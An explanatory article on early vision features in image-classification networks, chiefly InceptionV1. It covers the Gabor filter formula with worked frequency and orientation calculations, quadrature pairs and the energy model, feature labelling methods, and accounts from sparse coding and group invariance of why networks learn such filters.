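# Gabor filters, frequency detectors and rotated feature families in vision networks

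## What early vision features are and why many lack names

Early vision features are the simple visual patterns that the first few layers of an image-recognition network respond to, such as edges, colour changes, fine textures, short curves and small circles. The network learns them while it is trained to sort photographs into categories, and researchers discover them afterwards by examining its internals. A feature is a property of the input, which the network may represent with one neuron or a combination of neurons. Many of these features have no everyday name, so researchers have had to find other ways to describe them.

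Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the subject back to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus developed techniques for inspecting the filters of a network called AlexNet and found edge detectors in its early layers. In 2020 a group led by Chris Olah at OpenAI began the Circuits project, which tried to reverse-engineer one network neuron by neuron. They chose InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition's task of assigning photographs to 1,000 categories (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*). InceptionV1 is long obsolete as a classifier, but researchers still study it because so much is already known about it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) both returned to it with newer tools.

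### From pixels to activations

InceptionV1 takes a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel. Its first convolutional layer, conv2d0, has 64 filters. Each filter is a block of numbers called weights that spans 7 by 7 pixels and three colours, for a total of 147 weights. The layer applies a filter to a patch of the image by multiplying each weight by the pixel value under it, then adding up the products and a constant called the bias. The filter then moves two pixels along, and the layer repeats the calculation. The sum is large when bright areas of the patch fall on positive weights and dark areas fall on negative ones.

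One more step follows. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums alone. The number that comes out is the activation. For filter $k$ at position $p$ it is

$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{u,c} w_k(u,c)\, I(p+u,\,c)\Big),$$

where $I$ is the image, $u$ runs over the positions inside the filter, $c$ runs over the colours, $w_k$ holds the weights and $b_k$ is the bias. When the activation is above zero, researchers say that the neuron fires. ReLU keeps many neurons silent most of the time. *Curve Detectors*, a Circuits article on one family of neurons, gives figures for neuron 379 of the layer mixed3b: *Curve Detectors* puts its average value before ReLU at about −200, and the neuron fires in just 11% of cases.

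Each of the 64 filters in conv2d0 produces a 112 by 112 grid of activations, so every position has a list of 64 numbers, called its activation vector. The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses it for a single cell of a grid and calls the whole grid a channel. Later work on InceptionV1 mostly calls the whole channel a neuron, which makes sense because the same set of weights produces all 12,544 of its cells.

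Each later layer repeats the procedure on the previous layer's activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes every neuron as a linear combination of neurons in the previous layer, followed by ReLU. When an earlier neuron fires at some position in the filter, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Between some layers the network also applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and halves the width and height of the grid.

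A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position. In conv2d0 this is the 7 by 7 patch. The field widens with depth because each later filter combines outputs that each depend on a patch of the image. The widths below follow from the filter and step sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list.

| Layer | Filter size | Grid | Neurons | Receptive field (pixels across) | Some of what Olah's group found there |
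|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | 7 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11 | edges with less regard to exact position |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 1×1 to 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | up to 59 | curves, triangles, small circles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 1×1 to 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | up to 91 | object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, crude heads |

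These five layers hold 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the whole network. Unlike the first three, the last two (3a and 3b for short) have four parallel branches. One branch uses 1×1 filters, another 3×3, another 5×5, and the fourth pools first. The layer then stacks their outputs. In 3a, the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons.

### How researchers examine a neuron

The weights of conv2d0 apply directly to pixels, so researchers can view them as small images. Weights in deeper layers apply to the outputs of other neurons and can't be viewed this way, so researchers instead study images that make a neuron fire.

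Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a neuron. It starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) stresses that this gives causal evidence, because any departure from the noise is there only because it raised the activation. In practice, this procedure alone produces fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron, so researchers suppress them by penalizing abrupt changes between pixels or by jittering and rotating the image between steps. A single visualization can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in a later layer, mixed4a, whose optimized image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure was required to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture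 turned out to be a better description. One of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a furry-looking texture.

Dataset examples are real photographs that activate a neuron. Researchers usually collect the training images that excite the neuron most, but the strongest responses alone can mislead. Many of the top images for 3b:379 show clocks, so it could easily be mistaken for a clock detector, but it responds to the curve of the rim. To guard against this sort of error, Gorton divides the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and samples images at random from each.

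Researchers know the angle and radius of the curves in synthetic stimuli because they choose both when drawing them, while photographs come without such labels. Varying a single property of the stimulus and plotting the neuron's response gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience long before anyone applied it to artificial networks. For a neuron selective for orientation, the tuning curve peaks around the preferred angle and falls away on either side.

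Besides orientation, the most important property in early vision is spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles a pattern completes per unit of distance. If an image 224 pixels wide is covered in vertical stripes, alternately light and dark and each four pixels wide, one cycle takes eight pixels and the image has 28 cycles across. Doubling the width of the stripes halves the spatial frequency, to 14 cycles across the image, without changing the stripes' orientation or contrast. Fine fabric has high spatial frequencies, and an out-of-focus wall has mostly low ones.

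All of these methods can be applied to one neuron at a time, but a single neuron is sometimes the wrong unit to study. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron deep in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible common element. They suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo superposition by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present.

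### Shifts, groups and equivariance

Convolution has a symmetry built into it, and the mathematical vocabulary for that symmetry recurs in all the work on feature families. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Carrying out two of them in succession gives another member of the set, each has an inverse in the set, and doing nothing counts as a member too. The shifts of an image form a group: moving a picture three pixels right and then five more is the same as moving it eight, and moving it eight pixels left puts it back. (Strictly, this requires an image without borders. Pixels pushed out of a real frame are lost.)

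A group action is the rule for what each transformation does to a particular kind of object. The same shift can act on an image, by moving the pixels, and on a sheet of activations, by moving the activations. With that in place, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A function $f$ is equivariant if, for every transformation $g$ in the group and every input $x$,

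$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x).$$

A function is equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming the output. A function is invariant if transforming the input does not change the output, so that $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$.

Convolution satisfies the first equation for shifts, as the formula for $a_k(p)$ shows. Suppose every pixel moves by $t$, so that the new image is $I'(p) = I(p-t)$. The sum at position $p$ now uses the values $I(p+u-t)$, which the old sum used at position $p-t$. The weights are the same at both positions, so the new activation at $p$ equals the old activation at $p-t$, and the whole sheet of activations has moved by $t$. The largest activation on the sheet and the average are both invariant, because shifting the sheet changes neither. InceptionV1 averages its last grid of activations in this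 way just before it classifies the image.

Olah and colleagues note that this ignores pooling and striding, which means moving a filter more than one pixel at a time. Filters in conv2d0 move in steps of two pixels, so a shift of two pixels slides the sheet by one cell, while a shift of one pixel has no exact counterpart. By 3a and 3b, a cell corresponds to eight pixels. So even the symmetry that the designers built in is exact only for certain shifts, and only away from the borders.

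### The naming problem

In 2020 Olah's group sorted all 1,056 neurons into families of similar features, using feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights leading into and out of each neuron. The first layer, conv2d0, was easy to sort. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the work, 85% of its filters fall into two categories, lines and contrasting colours. By 3b there were more than a dozen categories. The group suspected that some families were real, but described many others as "categories of convenience" and acknowledged that some neurons had received only a few minutes' attention. They left open whether the taxonomy reflects true clusters or is just a handy arrangement for humans.

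Researchers found Mixed3b the most frustrating layer to describe. A number of its units cannot be described simply in terms of lines, colours or textures, but are not yet specific to any object either. Some appear to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

Letting a program assign the labels might avoid such judgement calls. *Network Dissection* (2017) does this with Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked which pixels belong to which concept. For each neuron, the program finds the areas of high activation, compares them with the marked areas for every concept, and keeps the concept with the highest overlap score. This score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), gives the number of concepts as 1,197,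 each corresponding to an English word. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept missing from the collection, however understandable the neuron is.

That limit affects early vision. When Olah's group compared their own findings with such labels, they found that likely curve and boundary detectors in layer 3b were listed as weak matches for objects that a layer that early could hardly detect. For example, the closest match for neuron 372 was "cat", but the neuron appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Cats have whiskers, so the label names something that tends to accompany the feature, but it omits the direction, which is part of what the neuron responds to.

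Good matches between units and human concepts are uncommon elsewhere too. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in ResNet, the network that scored as most interpretable, only a small fraction of units overlap with any concept by more than 4%, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

Automatic labelling has improved since then. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose a description and refine it over repeated rounds. It starts from a list of ImageNet category names, and on early layers it sometimes does worse than methods given words for colours and textures. But it beats them on average, and it is the only method in the comparison to score above 0.8 at every layer tested, where 0.5 is chance. The score comes from *CoSy* (2024), which checks whether images generated from the description activate the neuron more than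 control images do. Labelling can therefore succeed even when the starting list lacks the right word. But a description can pass this test without specifying the exact angle or scale, which are often the only differences between neurons in early vision.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reprints a trial that illustrates a related difficulty for people. The participant must pick the image that excites a certain neuron. The images that excite it least show corn, so the participant can answer correctly by ruling out corn but would struggle to describe the neuron's own pattern.

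Some neurons are hard to name because they combine several features. Olah's group could not place neuron 44 of conv2d1 in any family. Gorton's sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits it into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters, each of which can be described. A pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is consistent with this. GPT-5.4 rated generated images for 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE features, and the success rate was 28% for the neurons and 74% for the features. The test used one automated judge and a small sample, but the gap is wide.

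Even after neurons are split into features, some of those features have no name in ordinary language. We can describe these in two ways. One is to use a technical term. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) observes that the brain's early visual areas have long been described with compact mathematics, and some of that mathematics carries over to artificial networks. "Gabor filter" is one such term, for a filter shaped like a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. "High-low frequency detector" is a newer one, for a neuron that responds to fine texture on one side of its field and coarse or smooth texture on the other. The other way is to describe one member of a family as a template and give a rule for transforming it, such as rotating it through a series of angles, so the other members don't need their own names.

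## Gabor filters: the formula, the fit and why training produces them

A Gabor filter is a small patch of wave, so it responds to stripes or an edge of about the same width and direction at the same place in the image. Olah's group reported that Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters make up most of the first convolutional layer in every vision network they had examined. A Gabor filter is defined by a formula with five adjustable numbers, so researchers can test whether a trained filter is one by fitting the formula to it and measuring how far the filter differs from the best fit.

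### The Gabor function

The function multiplies a bell-shaped envelope, known as a Gaussian, by a cosine wave. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) uses a standard version to model brain responses. Written with wavelength in place of frequency, it is

$$g(x,y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\Big),$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta.$$

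Here $x$ and $y$ are distances in pixels from the filter's centre. The second line rotates the axes so that $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ runs along them.

| Symbol | Name | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | orientation | turns the whole filter; at 0 the stripes are vertical |
| $\lambda$ | wavelength | makes the stripes wider or narrower; the spatial frequency is $1/\lambda$ |
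| $\psi$ | phase | slides the stripes while the envelope stays in place |
| $\sigma$ | width | changes how far the envelope reaches, and so how many stripes are visible |
| $\gamma$ | aspect ratio | stretches the envelope along the stripes when it is below 1 |

Phase determines whether the filter matches a line or an edge. At $\psi=0$ the filter has a bright stripe down the middle and a dark stripe on each side, which matches a thin bright line. At $\psi=-90°$ it is bright on one side of the centre and dark on the other, which matches an edge. At $\psi=180°$ every weight has the opposite sign from its value at $\psi=0$, so the filter matches a dark line.

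Engineers often choose the other numbers to resemble biological vision. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses a bank of 42 Gabor filters with two to four visible oscillations. The oscillation counts and an aspect ratio of 0.5 are based on observations of early visual cortex, and the bank also includes an aspect ratio of 1 for contrast. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) puts fixed Gabor filters at four orientations, 45 degrees apart, in front of a classifier. It pairs a wavelength of 5.66 pixels with a $\sigma$ of 2.201, and a wavelength of 8 with a $\sigma$ of 3.128. The ratio of $\sigma$ to wavelength is about 0.39 in both cases, so the second filter is an enlarged copy of the first.

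### Position against frequency

A Fourier transform describes a pattern as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one. Applied to a filter, it shows how strongly the filter responds to gratings (regular stripes) of every spatial frequency and direction. For a Gabor filter the result is two Gaussian bumps, one at frequency $1/\lambda$ and a mirror image at $-1/\lambda$. Near the first bump, its size is approximately

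$$|G(u',v')|\approx\frac{\pi\sigma^2}{\gamma}\exp\Big(-2\pi^2\sigma^2\Big[\big(u'-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big)^2+\frac{v'^2}{\gamma^2}\Big]\Big),$$

where $u'$ and $v'$ are the frequencies across and along the stripes. The bump has a spread of $1/(2\pi\sigma)$ in the $u'$ direction. Multiplying this by $\sigma$, the spread in the image, always gives $1/(2\pi)$. Halving one spread therefore doubles the other, and no choice of parameters makes both small. The reason is that measuring a wavelength precisely takes several cycles, and several cycles take up space.

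A round filter ($\gamma=1$) with vertical stripes, a wavelength of 8 pixels and a $\sigma$ of 4 pixels has a preferred frequency of 1/8 = 0.125 cycles per pixel. Its frequency response is a Gaussian around that value, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\pi\times4)\approx0.040$. A Gaussian falls to half its height 1.18 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.047 here. The filter therefore responds at half strength or more to frequencies between 0.078 and 0.172, which correspond to stripes that repeat every 12.8 to 5.8 pixels. An octave is a doubling of frequency, and the upper limit is 2.2 times the lower one, so the bandwidth is $\log_2 2.2\approx1.1$ octaves.

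The same bump sets how precisely the filter measures direction. Turning a grating of the preferred frequency by 22 degrees halves the response. If $\sigma$ doubles to 8 pixels, the bandwidth shrinks to 0.55 octaves and the response halves at 11 degrees, but the filter covers twice the width and locates the stripes less precisely. Lowering the aspect ratio to 0.5 instead also reduces the angle to about 11 degrees, but it doesn't change the frequency bandwidth because the filter becomes longer only along its stripes. The two filters in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* both have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves, as they must if one is an enlarged copy of the other.

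The filter in this example needs about 25 pixels to fade out properly, but InceptionV1's first-layer filters are 7 pixels wide. They have room only for shorter waves, or for part of a wave cut off by the filter's border.

### Responses to a grating

Now apply the example filter to a vertical grating of the same wavelength, with brightness $\cos(2\pi(x-d)/\lambda)$, where $d$ is how far the grating has moved to the right. The response is again a sum of weights times pixels, and the product of two cosines is half the cosine of their difference plus half the cosine of their sum. The difference is the same at every pixel, while the sum is a wave of twice the frequency, which averages out to almost nothing under the envelope. The envelope's values add up to $2\pi\sigma^2\approx100.5$, so the response is

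$$R_c(d)\approx\pi\sigma^2\cos\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\approx50.3\,\cos\frac{2\pi d}{8}.$$

A grating perfectly aligned with the filter gives a response of 50.3. Shifting the grating by half a wavelength, or 4 pixels, puts the bright stripes on the negative weights and gives −50.3, which ReLU turns into zero. Rotating the aligned grating by 90 degrees gives 0.005, about a ten-thousandth of the best response, because each stripe then crosses both positive and negative weights, which nearly cancel.

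The filter is thus very selective for orientation, but a zero after ReLU could mean either that the image has no stripes of this kind or that it has strong ones in the wrong place. Moving the matching grating by only 2 pixels is enough to reduce the filter's output to zero.

### Combining two filters

A second filter solves this problem. Keep everything the same but set the phase to −90 degrees, so that a sine wave replaces the cosine. Two such filters, a quarter-cycle apart, are known as a quadrature pair. The sine filter's response to the shifted grating is $R_s(d)\approx50.3\sin(2\pi d/8)$, which is largest exactly where the cosine filter's response is zero. Squaring both and adding them gives

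$$E=R_c^2+R_s^2\approx50.3^2\Big(\cos^2\frac{2\pi d}{8}+\sin^2\frac{2\pi d}{8}\Big)=50.3^2,$$

and the shift $d$ has disappeared from the result.

| Grating | Cosine filter | Cosine filter after ReLU | Sine filter | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 50.3 | 50.3 | 0 | 2,527 |
| Shifted by 1 pixel | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 2,527 |
| Shifted by 2 pixels | 0 | 0 | 50.3 | 2,527 |
| Shifted by 4 pixels | −50.3 | 0 | 0 | 2,527 |
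| Turned by 90 degrees | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.00003 |

This is the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed in 1985 to explain how people perceive motion. Neuroscientists also use it to model complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge of a given orientation anywhere in their receptive field. Simple cells respond only when the edge is in a particular position. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* models simple cells as the individual filters of a quadrature pair and complex cells as the sum of their squared outputs. The sum doesn't preserve the exact position of the stripes, but it still indicates their rough position because it responds only to stripes within the envelope.

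InceptionV1 does something similar without squaring. Olah's group found a family of neurons in its second layer, conv2d1, that respond to an edge at one orientation, largely regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. They named these Complex Gabor neurons. Several first-layer Gabor filters with similar orientations excite each neuron, including pairs in which one filter is the negative of the other. The group reported that Gabor filters almost always come in such pairs, in InceptionV1 and other vision networks.

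The negatives are useful because ReLU discards a linear filter's negative responses. A filter with response $R$ outputs $\max(0,R)$, its negative outputs $\max(0,-R)$, and the two outputs add up to $|R|$, which doesn't depend on which stripes are light and which are dark. But a single opposite pair still gives zero when the grating is a quarter-wavelength from the position of strongest response, so the neuron needs other phases as well. In the example, adding the outputs of the cosine filter, the sine filter and both their negatives gives $|R_c|+|R_s|$, which ranges from 50.3 to 71.1 as the grating moves. The peak is 41% above the lowest value, whereas the energy model's output is constant. Eight filters with evenly spaced phases would reduce the variation to 8%.

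Max pooling between the two layers also adds tolerance for position. A conv2d1 neuron takes input from only one position in the pooled grid, but that position covers a 3 by 3 block of first-layer positions spaced two pixels apart. At one alignment of an eight-pixel wave, a filter still doesn't respond anywhere in the block, but its negative does. A Complex Gabor neuron therefore resembles a complex cell in what it responds to, but the calculation is different and the tolerance for position is only approximate.

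### From communication theory to trained networks

The physicist Dennis Gabor introduced the one-dimensional version in 1946, in a paper about communication. He wanted to describe signals such as speech in time and frequency at once, and he showed that a wave under a Gaussian envelope has the smallest possible joint spread in the two. John Daugman extended this result to two dimensions in 1985 and proposed the two-dimensional function as a model of simple cells. Two years later, Judson Jones and Larry Palmer tested the proposal by mapping the receptive fields of simple cells in cats and fitting a Gabor function to each one. They found that the remaining error looked like random noise.

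Some neuroscientists use derivatives of a Gaussian, or of a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one), which also describe these cells well. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which such derivatives match the cells more accurately than Gabor functions do. For filters with only one or two visible stripes, the formulas have nearly the same shape. For example, the first derivative of a Gaussian has one bright lobe and one dark lobe, like a short sine-phase Gabor filter.

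Researchers have also plotted the first-layer weights of artificial networks as images. AlexNet, the classifier that made image networks popular in 2012, has 96 first-layer filters, each 11 pixels wide. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) compares these filters with cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and notes that many of the filters respond to a limited band of spatial frequencies and orientations. This doesn't show that the Gabor formula fits them, because many other shapes are also selective for frequency and orientation.

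### How well the formula fits learned filters

Gabor functions fitted directly to filters have matched some well and others poorly. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes a model of sensory coding whose learned filters match Gabor functions almost perfectly, with errors barely distinguishable from zero on the scale used to plot the filters. The model then squares the filters' outputs and adds them in combinations, much as the energy model does.

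The results are less clear-cut for a classifier. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports fits for a network trained on small greyscale photographs of ten kinds of object. Its main convolutional layer for early vision has 64 filters, each 7 pixels wide. The 48 best-fitting filters have a mean correlation of 92.6% with their Gabor approximations, so the formula accounts for roughly 86% of the variation in their weights. That average excludes the other 16 filters, some of which are neither Gabor functions nor plain Gaussian blobs. An extra layer placed before the others, with a single filter that learned to respond to spots, also helped produce this result. Without that layer, the network learned a mixture of blobs and Gabor filters.

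Olah's group described the Gabor and colour-contrast filters in InceptionV1's first layer as messy compared with those in other networks. They suspected that little of the training signal had reached the early layers, because InceptionV1 predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train. One of these is batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations during training. The TF-Slim software library includes a later version of InceptionV1 that uses batch normalization, and its first-layer filters look much cleaner. The group thinks batch normalization is the likely cause, but comparing two finished networks can't rule out other differences in how they were trained.

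The formula fits much worse in the later layers of some modern networks. An ordinary convolutional filter has a separate grid of weights for each input channel. A depthwise convolution applies one grid to each channel and mixes the channels in a separate step, which makes the spatial pattern much easier to see. Babaiee and colleagues collected over a million depthwise filters in each of two sizes and trained a small network to compress each filter to a single number. They found about ten recurring patterns along that one dimension. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians or its first or second derivative, and a few look like crosses.

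These patterns cover 97% of the depthwise filters in a small version of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, but only 57% in another network called ConvMixer. The standard for a match was fairly loose. A 7-pixel filter counted if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest pattern was below 0.3. This corresponds to a correlation above 0.7, so the pattern had to explain only about half of the variation in the weights. The researchers also identified the patterns by eye. They left out each network's first layer because it learns Gabor-like filters, so their study doesn't contradict the older reports of Gabor filters. It shows that filters deeper in a network can have simple shapes of a different kind.

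Later work tested these shapes more strictly. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the collection to eight filters and found that most learned filters are close to one of the eight once it is multiplied by a constant and a second constant is added. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, then fitted formulas to all eight. One is a Gaussian blob, one sharpens the image, and six are first derivatives in the horizontal or vertical direction. In theory, a first derivative of a Gaussian should have twice as much variance across the edge as along it. Two of the six are centred and come close to this, with measured ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. The other four are between 0.5 and 0.7 pixels off-centre and do not have this ratio.

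None of the eight filters has several stripes. A first derivative of a Gaussian has a bandwidth of about 2.6 octaves, more than twice that of the example filter above, so it locates an edge well but gives little information about spatial frequency. None is diagonal either. Diagonal filters may be unnecessary, because a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical derivatives can give the derivative in any direction.

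Lindeberg and colleagues also tested whether their formulas could replace the learned filters. They swapped every depthwise filter in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny for the closest of the eight idealized ones, rescaled to match, without changing the rest of the network. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 65.7%, and the other five ways of fitting the formulas did worse, at 61% to 64%. When they instead fixed the idealized filters and trained everything else, the network reached 82.5%, against 82.8% for the original design. Small errors in shape therefore cause a large drop in accuracy when a network has adapted to its own filters, but the exact shapes seem to matter little if the network can adapt to new ones. Another version, which could adjust the size of each filter, reached 82.6%, and 63% of its depthwise filters were Gaussian blobs.

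Researchers can also directly view the first layer of most networks built on patches. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and its first layer applies the same set of filters to every square. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, shows the main components of these filters and describes them as plausible building blocks for fine detail within a patch. But each component is a mixture of all the filters, so it can look like a smooth wave even if no single filter does.

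*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) displays the complete first layer of ConvMixer, a convolutional network that divides the image into patches. Some filters are Gabor-like, others are coloured blobs or rough edge detectors, and some look like noise. For transformers, Nordström (2025) observes in *Quick ViTs* that the filters look qualitatively different in DINOv2, which learns without labels, and DeiT III, which learns to classify. The two training methods produce a similar difference in an architecture with the symmetries of a square built in.

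Transformers develop orientation tuning beyond the first layer of filters, mostly in their early and middle layers. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed gratings at 36 orientations to vision transformers from several families, extracted the models' internal features with sparse autoencoders, and measured the features' tuning. The half-width of a tuning curve is the angle at which the response has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor. It was typically between 15 and 40 degrees, which is also the usual range in V1 and includes the example filter's 22 degrees.

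Two measurement choices limit what these results can show about Gabor filters. Mohan and colleagues averaged responses over the whole image, so the tuning curves contain no information about the shape of a receptive field. They also combined responses to four phases of each grating by taking the root mean square, as in the energy model, which makes the measured tuning insensitive to phase whether or not the transformers are. How deep into the network the tuning persists depends on the training method. Orientation structure remained strong to about 60% of the network's depth in the DINO models, disappeared after about 10% in AIMv2, and was still growing at the last layer in a model trained to fill in missing parts of images.

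### Why waves

Classifiers learn Gabor filters even though their training goal doesn't specify them, and similar filters appear under very different goals. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists networks trained to classify images, encode them efficiently, keep their outputs stable over time or predict what comes next. Since the goals differ, it makes sense to look for a cause in the natural images these networks share.

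The first part of the explanation comes from symmetry. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and the covariance $C(p,q)$ measures how strongly the pixels at positions $p$ and $q$ vary together. Photographers can point a camera anywhere, so over many photographs the covariance depends almost entirely on the displacement between the two pixels and hardly at all on where they are. (Only almost, because skies tend to be at the top.) So $C(p,q)=c(p-q)$ for some function $c$. Multiplying this covariance by a wave of frequency $u$ gives

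$$\sum_q c(p-q)\,e^{2\pi i u\cdot q}=\Big(\sum_r c(r)\,e^{-2\pi i u\cdot r}\Big)e^{2\pi i u\cdot p}.$$

The right-hand side is the same wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on $p$, so waves are the eigenvectors of the covariance. They diagonalize it, which means that the amounts of different waves in an image are uncorrelated across images. The calculation holds for any shift-symmetric collection of images, though strictly the images must be infinite or wrap around at the borders.

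This explains the cosine in the Gabor function but not the envelope, because the waves in the calculation cover the entire image, while Gabor filters are small. Waves are also not the only filters with uncorrelated outputs. Once each output has been rescaled to the same variance, rotating the whole set of outputs leaves them uncorrelated, and the resulting filters may look nothing like waves. Covariance alone is therefore not enough to choose between these sets of filters.

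### Why local waves

Bruno Olshausen and David Field supplied the missing ingredient in 1996, which was sparsity. They looked for a dictionary of patterns $\phi_i$ from which one could rebuild any patch of a natural photograph using only a few patterns at a time. In outline, their method minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{patches}}\Big[\big\|I-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\big\|^2+\beta\sum_i S(a_i)\Big],$$

where $I$ is the patch, $a_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in it, and $S$ is a penalty that grows with the size of $a_i$, such as its absolute value. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding the patch, the second punishes using many patterns, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The method finds the best amounts for each patch, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the total, and repeats. The patterns start out random and end up small, striped and oriented, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

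A toy example shows why sparsity favours local patterns. Suppose one pixel in a row of 16 has the value 1, the rest are zero, and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A dictionary of single pixels describes the row with one coefficient of 1, for a penalty of 1. A dictionary of 16 complex waves needs all of them, each with a coefficient of magnitude 1/4, for a penalty of 4. For a row that contains one pure wave, the penalties are reversed, at 1 for the waves and 4 for the pixels. Natural images lie between these extremes. An edge is narrow in one direction but continues for some distance in the other, so describing it with short striped patterns gives a lower penalty than using single pixels or waves that cross the whole patch.

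*Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* makes the same point about the outputs of Gabor filters. If each region of an image has only a few prominent edges, most outputs will be close to zero, with strong responses at the edges. In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski searched for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated, and they also obtained oriented edge filters. Two different criteria that both use more than the covariance thus lead to similar shapes.

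The formula leaves out some of the useful structure that these methods learn. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) restricts the dictionary to exact Gabor functions and learns only the distribution of their parameters. Size, aspect ratio and spatial frequency change most during learning. Their distributions have long tails, probably because objects appear in photographs at every scale, and larger filters have correspondingly lower frequencies. Learning these distributions takes a tenth of the computation needed to learn unrestricted patterns. The resulting dictionary reconstructs images far better than Gabor functions with evenly spread parameters, but not as well as the unrestricted patterns.

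Sparse coding also doesn't fully explain why a classifier learns Gabor filters. InceptionV1 was not trained to rebuild images, and its training goal contains no term like $S$. Sparse coding shows that Gabor filters describe natural images efficiently, and an efficient description is plausibly a good starting point for recognizing objects. But this doesn't show how training on category labels produces these filters, or why some filters in InceptionV1's first layer are poorly formed. The poorly formed filters seem to have more to do with training difficulties than with the images.

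### What invariance can prove

Marchetti and colleagues start from the transformations that shouldn't change a network's output, rather than from image statistics. They prove that if a certain kind of network is invariant to a group of transformations, its weights must be that group's harmonics. For shifts, these are ordinary waves, but for other groups they can be matrices.

The simplest case shows how the proof works. Imagine a row of $d$ pixels that wraps around, and a single neuron that multiplies the pixels by complex weights $W$ and outputs the squared magnitude of the sum, $|W\cdot x|^2$. Suppose that the output never changes when the input shifts by one pixel. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights must give the same output as the original ones for every possible input. Two sets of weights can do this only if they are equal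 up to a constant factor $c$ of magnitude 1. Each step along the row therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor. After $d$ steps the row returns to its start, so $c^d=1$, and the only solutions are

$$W(n)=W(0)\,e^{2\pi i kn/d}$$

for some whole number $k$. The real part of such a wave is a cosine and the imaginary part is a sine, a quarter-cycle apart. The squared magnitude adds the squares of the two, so this neuron is the energy model without an envelope.

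Marchetti and colleagues extend the argument to groups in which the order of the transformations matters, and to networks that are only approximately invariant. They also trained small networks of this type on random signals and recovered the group's full multiplication table from the learned weights. This worked for three groups with six or eight members, usually even with added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5.

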